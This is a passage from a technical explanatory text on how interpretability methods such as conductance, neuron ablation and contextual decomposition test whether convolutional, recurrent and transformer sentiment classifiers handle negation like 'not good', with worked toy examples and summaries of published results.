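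Conductance matches the change in output in every row, but completeness guarantees this when the layer has only one unit. In a layer of 256 filters, completeness fixes only the sum, and the division among filters depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to *x*₁, whereas changing one input at a time and averaging over both orders assigns half to each input. They argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Completeness does not single out the straight path either, since other paths also satisfy it (*Using the Path of Least Resistance to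 Explain Deep Networks*, 2025).

### Does conductance predict the effect of ablation?

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked conductance by ablating the filters one at a time on 100 random inputs from SST and recording each change in the score. They then computed, for each input, the correlation between these changes and each of the four measures. The averages were:

| Measure | Correlation with the ablation scores |
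|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Activation | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 |

Activation does poorly because this network's filters never output negative values, while their effects on the prediction can be positive or negative. Internal influence leaves out how the unit changes along the path and can get the sign wrong, as in the last row of the toy table. The paper attributes the negative correlation to one of the missing factors, the word vectors, whose values are mostly negative.

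They call the 0.99 "somewhat artifactual". Gradient times activation multiplies a filter's value by the slope of the score at that point. This directly estimates how much the score changes when that filter is ablated and the others keep their values. The estimate is close whenever the score is roughly linear in that filter, which is probably common here because only ten neurons and the output layer come after the filters. Conductance instead divides up the change in score from an empty input to the full sentence, with all the filters changing together.

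In this network, gradient times activation predicts the effect of removing one filter better than conductance does, and it takes less computation. But the lower correlation does not make conductance a worse measure of importance.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well conductance predicts the effect of resetting many neurons at once in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their baseline values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second layer, conductance did no better than the gradient times each neuron's difference from its baseline, with average errors of 255.5 and 255.3 respectively. They warn against expecting similar results elsewhere, because saturation can make the gradient misleading.

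In the conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) replaced the ablation correlations with a test of whether the top-ranked filters carry useful information. They took a similar network that sorts questions by the type of answer required, and trained a simple classifier on the five filters that each measure ranked highest. The classifier reached 86.6% accuracy with the filters chosen by conductance and 73.2% with those chosen by gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 93.6% and 91.4%. Conductance is therefore a reasonable way to find influential filters, although neither the ablation correlations nor this test involved negation.

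### Positive filters and negative filters

The 2018 version also reports the sign of every filter's conductance on about 4,000 SST sentences. Nearly all the filters pushed the prediction only towards positive or only towards negative. Within a single sentence, the two groups usually had opposing effects, so the final score was the difference between many positive and negative contributions.

Part of this split between filters follows from the architecture. If a filter's output is never negative and the final score multiplies it by a fixed weight, zeroing the filter can only move the score in one direction. The layer of ten neurons leaves a little room for that direction to vary. Many filters whose effect changed direction from one input to another would have been a more surprising result.

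Still, the division limits how such a network can process "not good". A filter for "good" that pushes towards positive cannot push towards negative when "not" comes first. Either its value must drop, or a negative filter must respond to the whole phrase.

### The sentences behind the two sets of filters

To find negation filters, Dhamdhere and colleagues gave the network the input "this is not good". They looked for filters with high total conductance, much of it from the words "not good", and found three. To check whether these filters did something else on other inputs, they ran about 4,000 SST inputs through the network and listed sentences on which any of the three had high conductance. They repeated the procedure for "not bad", which gave a different set of filters.

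The paper prints eight sentences for "not good". Three contain "not": "if not memorable", "not particularly flattering" and "nothing if not sincere". The last phrase means "very sincere", so the filters responded to the wording and not to a reversal of meaning. Three others have no negator but contain a diminisher (a word that weakens what it applies to): "barely", "mildly amusing" and "at least a minimal appreciation". The remaining two, one praising an "engaging criminal romp" and one beginning "Conceptually brilliant", contain neither. The paper describes the list as a mixture of negation, diminishing and "some stray errors".

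The list for "not bad" is more consistent. Nine of its ten sentences contain a negator, and in six of them the negator applies directly to a negative word, as in "never boring", "never fails", "not too pretentious" and "never lethargic". None of the ten contains "bad", and only one contains "not". This is the paper's best evidence that the filters respond to a range of negators and negative words, and not just to one fixed phrase.

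Kim's results suggest how this can happen. Before training on SST, the four nearest neighbours of "n't" included "os" and "ireland"; afterwards they were "not", "never", "nothing" and "neither". "Bad" was among the four nearest neighbours of "good" before training, but not after. A filter multiplies word vectors by fixed weights, so it gives similar scores to words with similar vectors. A filter that learns "not bad" will therefore also respond to "never boring".

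From these lists the authors infer that the network "does understand negations, and has dedicated filters for handling negations", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The lists show what the filters respond to, and high conductance shows that the filters contributed to those predictions. But the lists contain only sentences with high conductance, so they leave out any negated sentences on which the filters had no effect. The paper also does not report whether the network classified the listed sentences correctly, and it reports no test of removing the negation filters and rescoring negated sentences.

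### What a removal test would look like

SST's phrase labels make such a test possible. The experimenter would choose the negation filters on one part of the data, mean-ablate them, and then rescore examples from another part: negated phrases, the sentiment words alone, the negators alone, and sentences without negation.

If the "not good" filters carry out negation, removing them should shrink only the interaction, as in the last row of the opening section's ablation table. If the score for "good" also falls, the filters contribute to positive sentiment in general. Removing the same number of other filters with similar conductance would show how much damage to expect from removing that many filters.

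A weak effect would be hard to interpret, because other filters may serve the same function. In an image-recognition network, Dhamdhere and colleagues changed the predicted label by removing only 3.7 filters on average. They give no such count for the sentiment network, which they describe as redundant, with a relatively large number of filters influencing every input. The experimenter should therefore remove progressively more filters, starting with those most specific to negation. Even a unit with a very clear response pattern may matter little, which is also possible for the "sentiment neuron" of a language model.

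### High and low scores for the same filter

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, examined the word sequences that such filters score highly and the ones they score low. They trained small networks with windows of two to four words on reviews of films, electronic products and businesses. Their analysis uses the fact that a filter's score for a sequence is a sum, with one term for each word in its position. These are some of the scores from one filter trained on the product reviews:

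| Sequence | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| is only good | 2.3 | −2.82 | 2.8 | 2.28 |
| is no good | 2.3 | −1.88 | 2.8 | 3.22 |
| is extremely useful | 2.3 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.5 |
| is not useful | 2.3 | −3.4 | 3.96 | 2.86 |

"Not" in the middle position subtracts 3.4 from the total, whatever word follows it. "Good" still adds 2.8 after "not", so the penalty keeps the total low without reversing the score of "good".

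Max pooling always passes on the highest-scoring window, even if no window in the text matches the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter and set all values below it to zero. This discarded about 44% of the pooled values on the film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. Values below the threshold therefore carry little information for the classifier. The total for "is surprisingly good" is above its filter's threshold and the total for "is not good" is below it, so "not" keeps the phrase from counting as praise.

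This does not yet make the phrase negative, which requires another filter that pushes towards the negative class. In one negative review, such a filter gave "did n't work" a score of 4.83, and all three words added to that score. The networks in this study thus used both routes that the division of labour allows.

A single filter can detect more than one kind of phrase. When Jacovi and colleagues grouped the high-scoring sequences of a positive filter trained on business reviews, 83% followed a pattern like "was super intriguing", and the other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong". In these reviews "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't", so the filter had learned to treat it as a sign of praise even without the negator. A review that warned "things go wrong when it rains" would match the same pattern.

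### "Not good" as a stored pattern

A filter adds up word scores, but it can still produce an interaction between "not" and "good" because it applies a non-linear function to the sum. Suppose a two-word filter gives 2 to "not" in its first position and 2 to "good" in its second, adds a constant of −3, and replaces any negative result with 0. Its output is 1 for "not good" and 0 if either or both words are missing, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the network multiplies the filter's output by −3, this one filter supplies the entire interaction of −3.0 in the invented "not good" classifier from the opening section.

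A second filter, with a positive weight, can do the same for "not bad". Together the two filters classify both phrases correctly, but the network contains no general rule for what "not" does to the word after it. Each filter matches a short pattern, and similar word vectors let it match phrases such as "never boring" too. The convolutional network of Janizek and colleagues confidently labelled "this movie was not bad" as negative, possibly because it had learned only one of the two patterns.

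An earlier convolutional network had a unit that looks more like a general detector of negators. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner et al., 2014) lists the seven-word sequences that most strongly activated four first-layer units in a classifier trained on SST.

*A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) labels one filter "NOT". Its top five phrases include "n't have any huge laughs in its" and "n't stop me from enjoying much of". These share a negator but no sentiment word, and the first is a complaint while the second is closer to praise. Such a unit detects the negator, and later layers combine it with other words. That network had a second convolutional layer for this purpose, unlike the one in *How Important Is a Neuron?*.

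### Negators far from their target

If the classifier handles negation through stored patterns, it should do so less well when "not" is far from the word it negates. A six-word window can hold "not" and "good" only if at most four words stand between them. In "I do not think that this is a good film" there are five, so none of the 256 filters can cover both words. The ten neurons after the pooling step could still combine one filter that responds to "not" with another that responds to "good". But max pooling discards the positions, so these neurons have little information about whether "not" applies to "good" or to some other word in the review.

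Distance between words also matters inside the window, because each word score belongs to a fixed position. A filter that matches "not good" does not automatically match "not so good" or "not nearly as good". Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2015) used these phrases in *Molding CNNs for text* to argue that fixed windows handle variable spacing poorly. Their filters can skip words, and each skipped word reduces the weight of the match by a constant factor. On five-class SST, their network reached 50.6%, compared with 47.2% for their own standard convolutional network. The gain may not come from skipping words, because their filters also multiply word features instead of adding them. They did not report accuracy on negated sentences separately.

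Inserting neutral words between "not" and "good" one at a time and recording the score after each insertion could test the prediction without examining the network's internals. A classifier that relies on stored patterns should give uneven results at short distances, depending on which spacings its filters have learned, and should largely lose the effect of "not" on "good" once the pair no longer fits in the longest window. The inserted words must be chosen carefully, because a phrase such as "do not think" may itself be a stored negative pattern and produce the right label for another reason. A transformer has no such fixed cut-off, because an attention head is not limited to a window of a few words.

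## Removing the sentiment neuron from a language model

A convolutional classifier trained on sentiment labels uses many filters, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of them push the prediction in only one direction. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, described a recurrent network trained without any sentiment labels. One of its 4,096 hidden units, which became known as the sentiment neuron, nevertheless separated positive reviews from negative ones. Two years later, other researchers deleted this unit from a sentiment classifier's inputs, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy.

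### How a sparse classifier exposed the unit

Radford and colleagues trained the language model for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character of a text. The model is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each new character also changes how the previous state affects the next one.

To classify a review, the researchers ran it through the model and took the 4,096 numbers in the model's memory after the last character, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. An L1 penalty added a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, so many features that contributed little ended up with a weight of zero. The sentiment neuron's weight stood out among the few that remained.

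The classifier reached 91.8% on two-class SST, compared with a previous best of 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post about the same model, the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match Kim's convolutional network.

On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on the sentiment neuron gave 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier using all 4,096 units gave 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that this one neuron holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

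They also tested whether the unit affects the model's own output by fixing the unit's value at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews. With the unit at 1, one sample began "Just what I was looking for". With the unit at −1, the samples included complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some also contained praise, such as "Great little item". They suggest this may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed random samples and did not count how often the sentiment matched the setting. Still, the test shows that the unit influences the model's output, which classification accuracy alone could not show.

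### What the unit does at "not a good"

The model reads one character at a time, so OpenAI could plot the unit's value after every character. The plot shows large jumps at words such as "best" and "horrendous". The value also changes at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" carries no sentiment.

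In *Sentiment Neuron*, an independent blog post, Chada (2017) examined the released model on Yelp reviews. The sentiment unit, number 2388, became more negative at phrases such as "not a good" and "slow". Its sign alone classified about 93.67% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.86% for a classifier trained on all the units. The failures included a sarcastic opening that the unit scored as positive and a review where the unit stayed positive despite clearly negative phrases.

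The drop at "not a good" may occur simply because the model treats "not" as a negative word, so it does not show that the model reverses "good". Chada also generated text from the opening "I can't" with the unit fixed to positive. One result, "I can't wait to try the other flavors", is positive despite the negator, but another, "I can't believe I bought this book", could easily be a complaint.

The evidence on negation consists of examples like these. Radford and colleagues do not discuss negation, and Chada did not count how often the unit moves in the right direction after "not". Measuring this would require recording the unit's value on pairs such as "this is good" and "this is not good", before and after "good" and again after the full stop, where the value often changes a lot.

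Researchers have run more controlled tests on other recurrent networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used a toy language in which each word has a value from −2 to 2. A negator reverses the values of the next four words, and an intensifier doubles the value of the next word. The correct running total is known after every word, so any error in the network's total is easy to see.

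### Removing the unit and retraining the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, worked with the weights that Radford and colleagues had released. They ran each text through the full language model, deleted the sentiment neuron's value from the 4,096 features, and trained a new logistic regression on the remaining 4,095. They also trained one on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used a set of short film reviews (MR) and a set of Amazon customer reviews (CR). The accuracies, in per cent, were:

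| Features | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets. Accuracy on SST rose by 0.11 points, which is only about two sentences in a test set of the standard size. The paper suggests that the unit hinders the classifier on that dataset, but it is safer to treat the accuracy as unchanged.

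A further experiment deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn and retrained the classifier each time. The best result on SST was 92.15%, which is about seven more sentences classified correctly than with all the units. With 4,096 comparisons, the largest gain could easily be that big by chance, and deleting several of the seemingly harmful units together brought no substantial gain.

The remaining units held a lot of information about sentiment. A few were individually almost as accurate as the sentiment neuron. Deleting units in order of their classifier weights, starting with the largest, reduced accuracy on SST to the sentiment neuron's level only when about 100 units were left. Most of 1,000 classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen units each also beat the sentiment neuron. These results contradict the claim that almost all the information about sentiment is in that unit. They don't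 make it a poor predictor, because 100 units have an obvious advantage over one.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the language model. It too developed a unit whose weight stood out, but with the opposite sign, so that high values meant negative sentiment. A reproduction by Nvidia had given the same result. The sign has no significance, because reversing a unit's value, along with the weights that write to it and read from it, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The reappearance of such a unit after retraining suggests that the architecture and the data favour it, even though a classifier can do without it.

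Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test text cut the accuracy of a classifier using all units of the model's final state from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text still reached 89.13%. The final state therefore depends heavily on the last words. The test did not include endings such as "not wonderful", which would have shown whether a negator weakens this effect.

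### Why a good predictor can be dispensable

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose one unit has the value +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose a hundred other units have values of ±0.2, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one of them is right only 58% of the time. When all hundred are added together, the signal grows to ±20 but the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 10, so the sign of the sum is also right 97.7% of the time.

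An L1 penalty favours the strong unit because the weak units need five times as much total weight to produce the same signal. If a classifier puts all its weight on the strong unit, deleting that unit without retraining reduces accuracy to 50%. Retraining on the weak units brings it back to 97.7%. Radford and colleagues measured how much the other units add when the sentiment neuron is already present. That contribution can be small even if the other units could replace the neuron.

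Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of retraining in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* They trained a classifier that predicted English parts of speech from the hidden units of a translation model with 93.5% accuracy. Keeping only the 10% of units with the most important weights and setting the others to zero reduced accuracy to 69.8%. Retraining the classifier on the same 10% raised it to 89.1%. For the least important 10%, accuracy was 15.8% without retraining and 80.6% with it.

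A classifier that spreads its weights over many neurons can also keep its accuracy when some are deleted, even without retraining. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used an L1 penalty to select 53 to 92 BERT neurons that help distinguish AI-written from human text. It then mean-ablated them in a classifier that used all 9,216 neurons and a penalty that encourages many small weights. Accuracy hardly changed for five of the six text generators and fell by about 1.1 points for the sixth.

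All these tests concern a classifier attached to a model. Donnelly and Roegiest never switched the sentiment neuron off inside the language model, so it could still influence the other units at every character. Their result shows that the other units contain enough information to classify sentiment, but some of that information may have come from the sentiment neuron. Testing this would require holding the neuron constant while the model reads the text, then training a classifier on the other units. One could also measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next character.

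Recent work confirms that a classifier may read information from a model that the model itself does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features used by a classifier of true and false statements with those used by the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The most important features for each overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features in both groups changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the classifier used.

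A harmless deletion does not show that the model doesn't use the information, because other directions may still carry it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed one informative direction from the activations of small sequence models and found that a retrained classifier was as accurate as before. When it removed all the directions from which the classifier could read the information, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy.

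### Selective units and important units

The sentiment neuron drew attention because it responds so differently to positive and negative reviews. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such selectivity predicts how much a network needs a unit. They defined the selectivity of a unit as

(*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest),

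where *μ*_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and *μ*_rest its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

The researchers trained three image classifiers, set units to zero one at a time, and measured the increase in test loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

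Morcos and colleagues chose zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. This is the reverse of the opening section's example, in which a unit normally stays close to 5. Many units in these networks are probably at or near zero for most images, which would make zero more typical of them than their mean.

The study covers only image classifiers and measures only selectivity for the classes that the network predicts. A unit for "not" would be selective for a feature of the input, and according to the study, the results may not carry over to such units.

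A small average drop in accuracy can also hide damage to a particular class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing some units greatly lowers accuracy on a few classes but barely changes overall accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that gains on other classes can even cancel the loss. The same could happen with negation. If 5% of the test sentences contain a negated sentiment word and removing a unit lowers accuracy on them by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only one point. Donnelly and Roegiest report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether the sentiment neuron matters more for negated sentences.

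Redundancy is another problem for single-unit tests. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that matched the results of Morcos and colleagues when removing units one at a time, but found selectivity beneficial when removing more and more units together. Single-unit ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units during training in order to perform well.

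### A unit for "no", "not" and "nothing" in a translation model

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 LSTM models, most of them to translate from English. They reasoned that separately trained models should learn the same important properties, so they ranked each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another model. In an English–Spanish model, they set the top 10% of units (50 of 500) to zero without retraining. This lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points when they removed the bottom 10%.

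Some single units had a specific effect. Changing the value of one unit that tracks verb tense turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. Grammatical gender was much harder to control, and even changing five units succeeded in only 21% of cases.

Dalvi and colleagues used a similar ranking. Setting the top 50 units (2.5%) to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. They also listed the words that most strongly activate certain units. The list for unit 1960 of an English–French model is "no", "No", "not", "nothing", "nor", "neither", "or", "none", "whether" and "appeal". Seven of these are negators, and they conclude that the unit is "learning negation".

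The list shows only that unit 1960 responds to negators. The paper includes no experiment that removes this unit by itself, so it does not show whether French translations would then lose their negation. The large drop from removing 50 units does not show this either, because many of the top-ranked units track a word's position in the sentence, and the paper does not link the drop to unit 1960.

These studies show that translation depends heavily on a small share of the units. But they rank units by agreement between models, whereas Morcos and colleagues ranked them by selectivity, so the results do not conflict. Dalvi and colleagues also found some support for the earlier result. Removing the units that best predict parts of speech or word meanings damaged translation less than removing the units that agreed most between models, but more than removing those that agreed least.

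### Sentiment and negation neurons in recent models

Researchers have since found narrower units in transformers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes two MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that, unlike unit 1960, respond to combinations of words. One is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "don't hesitate", and the other is active on negative words after a contraction with "not". However, the paper calls these examples anecdotal.

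Later studies mostly examine groups of neurons. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for sentiment neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Comparing positive and negative texts with neutral ones did not work well, because 53% of the neurons it flagged were the same for both. In layer 21, it still found ten neurons tied only to positive sentiment and ten tied only to negative. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the highest-ranked emotion neurons in every layer of a language model. Zeroing two to four per layer sharply reduced the emotion score, and zeroing up to 128 reduced it only a little further. That score measures the model's internal activations, so it does not directly show how the model's text changed.

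Removing a group of selective neurons can do fairly specific damage. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied words with several meanings, such as "bank". Ablating the GPT-2 neurons that distinguish the meanings lowered accuracy on this task by 8 points, from 73%, while ablating other neurons lowered it by less than 1 point. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found the same pattern for speech, where switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion.

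Single neurons can still have a large effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron involved in naming state capitals. Changing its value switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the paper's examples.

But the effect of changing one neuron may depend on whether others are changed too. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) reports an example in a RoBERTa emotion classifier. Changing neuron 700 changed the predicted sentiment of a sentence about a horror podcast, but changing neurons 436 and 744 at the same time cancelled the effect. Single-neuron and group effects differed in this way in 0.96% of cases.

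Yoon and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of negation. Among 353,280 MLP neurons in a large language model, the top 1% accounted for 39.7% of the positive attribution scores related to negation. Patching 256 selected neurons raised the log-probability of the model's original answer by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47. This shifted the normalised gap between the two answers by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for 256 random neurons. The effect is concentrated in a small part of the model but still involves many neurons. Which neurons matter also varies with the subject of the question. When Yoon and colleagues selected the top 256 separately for each type of fact, on average only 21.5% of them were also in the overall top 256.

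## Measuring the joint effect of "not" and the word it negates

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) measured the joint effect of "not" and the word it negates in LSTM sentiment classifiers, using a method called contextual decomposition. The network reads the full sentence, with no words or units removed, and the method then splits each of the network's internal states into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. Deleting or patching neurons can show that a prediction depends on them, but it does not measure this joint effect.

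### Splitting the state of an LSTM

An LSTM keeps two vectors as it reads. The cell *c* is its running memory. The hidden state *h* passes to the next step and, after the last word, to the classifier. Each new word updates them as follows:

*cₜ* = *fₜ* · *cₜ₋₁* + *iₜ* · *gₜ*

*hₜ* = *oₜ* · tanh(*cₜ*)

Here *gₜ* is the new content, with values between −1 and 1. The three gates have values between 0 and 1. The gate *fₜ* sets how much of the old memory to keep, *iₜ* sets how much of the new content to add, and *oₜ* sets how much of the memory to pass on. To compute *gₜ* or a gate, the network adds a term from the current word, a term from the previous hidden state and a constant (the bias), then squashes the sum with tanh or a similar function.

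Contextual decomposition splits the hidden state into two parts, *hₜ* = β*ₜ* + γ*ₜ*, and splits the cell state in the same way. β is the contribution from the chosen phrase alone, and γ is everything that involves any other word. The classifier multiplies the final hidden state by its weights *W*, so *W*β is the phrase's score and *W*β + *W*γ is the network's logit.

Two operations make the split difficult. The first is the squashing, because tanh(*y*₁ + *y*₂) is not tanh(*y*₁) + tanh(*y*₂). Murdoch and colleagues add the terms in every possible order, note how much each term changes the result when it enters, and take the average. With two terms, the share of *y*₁ is

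½ [tanh(*y*₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(*y*₁ + *y*₂) − tanh(*y*₂)].

There are never more than four terms, so there are at most 24 orders. The results improved when the bias always came first.

The second difficulty is that the network multiplies gates by contents. Once each factor is a sum, the product expands into pairs of terms. A pair belongs to β if both terms come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other is a bias. A pair that involves a word outside the phrase belongs to γ, as does the product of two biases. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate *oₜ*, because doing so brought no improvement.

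### "Not good" in a network with one unit

In this example with invented numbers, an LSTM with one hidden unit has read "not", which left −0.4 in its cell, and now reads "good". "Good" contributes +1 to the new content *g*, and the state left by "not" contributes −2, so *g* = tanh(−1) = −0.76.

Adding "good" first raises the value from 0 to tanh(1), a change of 0.76. Adding it second raises the value from tanh(−2) to tanh(−1), a change of 0.20. The share for "good" is the average of these two changes, 0.48, which leaves −1.24 for "not".

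The input gate has a bias of 0 and receives +2 from "good" and nothing from "not". The bias alone would set the gate to 0.50, and "good" raises it by 0.38. Multiplying the gate by the new content gives four products:

| Part of the gate | Part of the new content | Product | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias, 0.50 | "good", 0.48 | 0.24 | "good" |
| "good", 0.38 | "good", 0.48 | 0.18 | "good" |
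| bias, 0.50 | "not", −1.24 | −0.62 | "not" |
| "good", 0.38 | "not", −1.24 | −0.47 | only the whole phrase "not good" |

The forget gate keeps half of the old −0.4, which adds −0.20 for "not". The cell now holds 0.42 from "good" alone, −0.82 from "not" alone and −0.87 from the two together. Averaging over orders again divides the last tanh. If the output gate and the classifier's weight multiply everything by 2, the scores are +0.56 for "good", −1.33 for "not" and −1.40 for "not good". Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score gives an interaction of −1.40 − 0.56 + 1.33 = −0.63.

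In the same network, replacing the vector of "good" with zeros raises the logit from −1.40 to −1.19, so its leave-one-out score is about −0.2. By that measure "good" is slightly negative, whereas contextual decomposition gives it a positive score.

The interaction also differs, at about −1.4 with the formula from the opening section and −0.63 with the decomposition. Both values are legitimate. The formula measures how the network's output changes across four texts, while the decomposition divides up the computation on one text.

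The method's main advantage is that the network never has to read "not" with the next word removed, so the scores do not depend on how the network reacts to damaged sentences. But the averaging still involves some removal. It uses tanh(1), the value the new content would have had if "not" had contributed nothing at that one point. This value never occurred when the network read "not good".

### Tests on film and business reviews

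Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on two-class SST, where it reached 87.2% accuracy, and another on Yelp business reviews, where it misclassified 4.6%. The Yelp set has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, which average 160 words. To save computation, they tested the scoring methods on a random subset of Yelp reviews with at most 40 words.

The paper compared contextual decomposition with leave-one-out, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the word vector, and cell decomposition, an earlier method that splits the LSTM's output into one score per word. The first test compared each method's word scores with the word weights of a logistic regression. The second used SST reviews containing a long phrase (between one and two thirds of the review) whose human label is the opposite of the review's label. A good method should score the positive phrases higher than the negative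 ones. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for this difference, which is 0 when no score threshold has a larger share of the positive phrases than of the negative phrases above it, and 1 when every positive phrase scores higher than every negative one.

| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × word vector | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
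| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

On single words, contextual decomposition does only slightly better than integrated gradients on SST, and it does worse than cell decomposition on Yelp. Contextual decomposition has a larger advantage on phrases. In the second test, integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

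A similar test on Yelp used phrases of up to five words that contain a strong sub-phrase of the opposite sentiment. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Across the dataset, the other methods gave positive and negative sub-phrases nearly identical distributions of scores, while contextual decomposition gave them clearly different ones.

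A method does well on these tests if it recovers the sentiment that a phrase has by itself. Leave-one-out scores do not measure that, so a negative score for "favorite" may still be correct. The tests also compare scores with human labels or a second, simpler model, and neither shows how the LSTM arrived at its prediction.

### The negation experiment

To find examples of negation, the researchers searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words. The treebank splits each phrase into two parts. The first part had to contain a negator among its first two words, and the second had to have a positive or negative label. Because the labels are noisy, the search also accepted phrases with a non-neutral label whose second part merely contained a non-neutral phrase. The negators were "not", "n't", "never", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "none", "nowhere", "lacks" and "remotely".

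The human label of the whole phrase determined its group. "Isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" a negative one. For each phrase, Murdoch and colleagues computed

interaction = score(whole phrase) − score(negator) − score(negated part),

and compared the results with the interactions in all phrases of fewer than five words.

Contextual decomposition clearly separated the positive and negative negations into two groups, towards the two ends of the distribution for all phrases. Negation thus produced some of the strongest interactions in the network, in the direction that the human labels imply. With leave-one-out, the only other method compared that can compute interactions, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero, which the paper interprets as a high rate of missed negations. The paper presents these results as plots and does not quantify the overlap.

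Leave-one-out scores give the interaction the wrong sign in this formula, because each single-word score being subtracted already includes the interaction. For the invented classifier in the opening section, the result is +3.0 instead of −3.0. The paper does not mention this reversal, which would swap the positive and negative groups but could not make them overlap.

Murdoch and colleagues conclude that their LSTM "learns a negation mechanism". The interactions show that the network doesn't process a negated phrase as just the sum of its words, which is better evidence than a list of phrases that activate a filter. But they don't show that the network has one mechanism for all negators. The method also provides a vector for each interaction, and the nearest neighbours of "not bad" include "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails". This suggests that the network represents different negated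 phrases similarly. Either a general rule or many patterns over similar word vectors could explain this.

The examples came from the network's training data, so its handling of negation may look more consistent than it would on new sentences. The experiment also did not change the network's internals to check whether the phrase scores predict its behaviour.

### Other ways to divide the same computation

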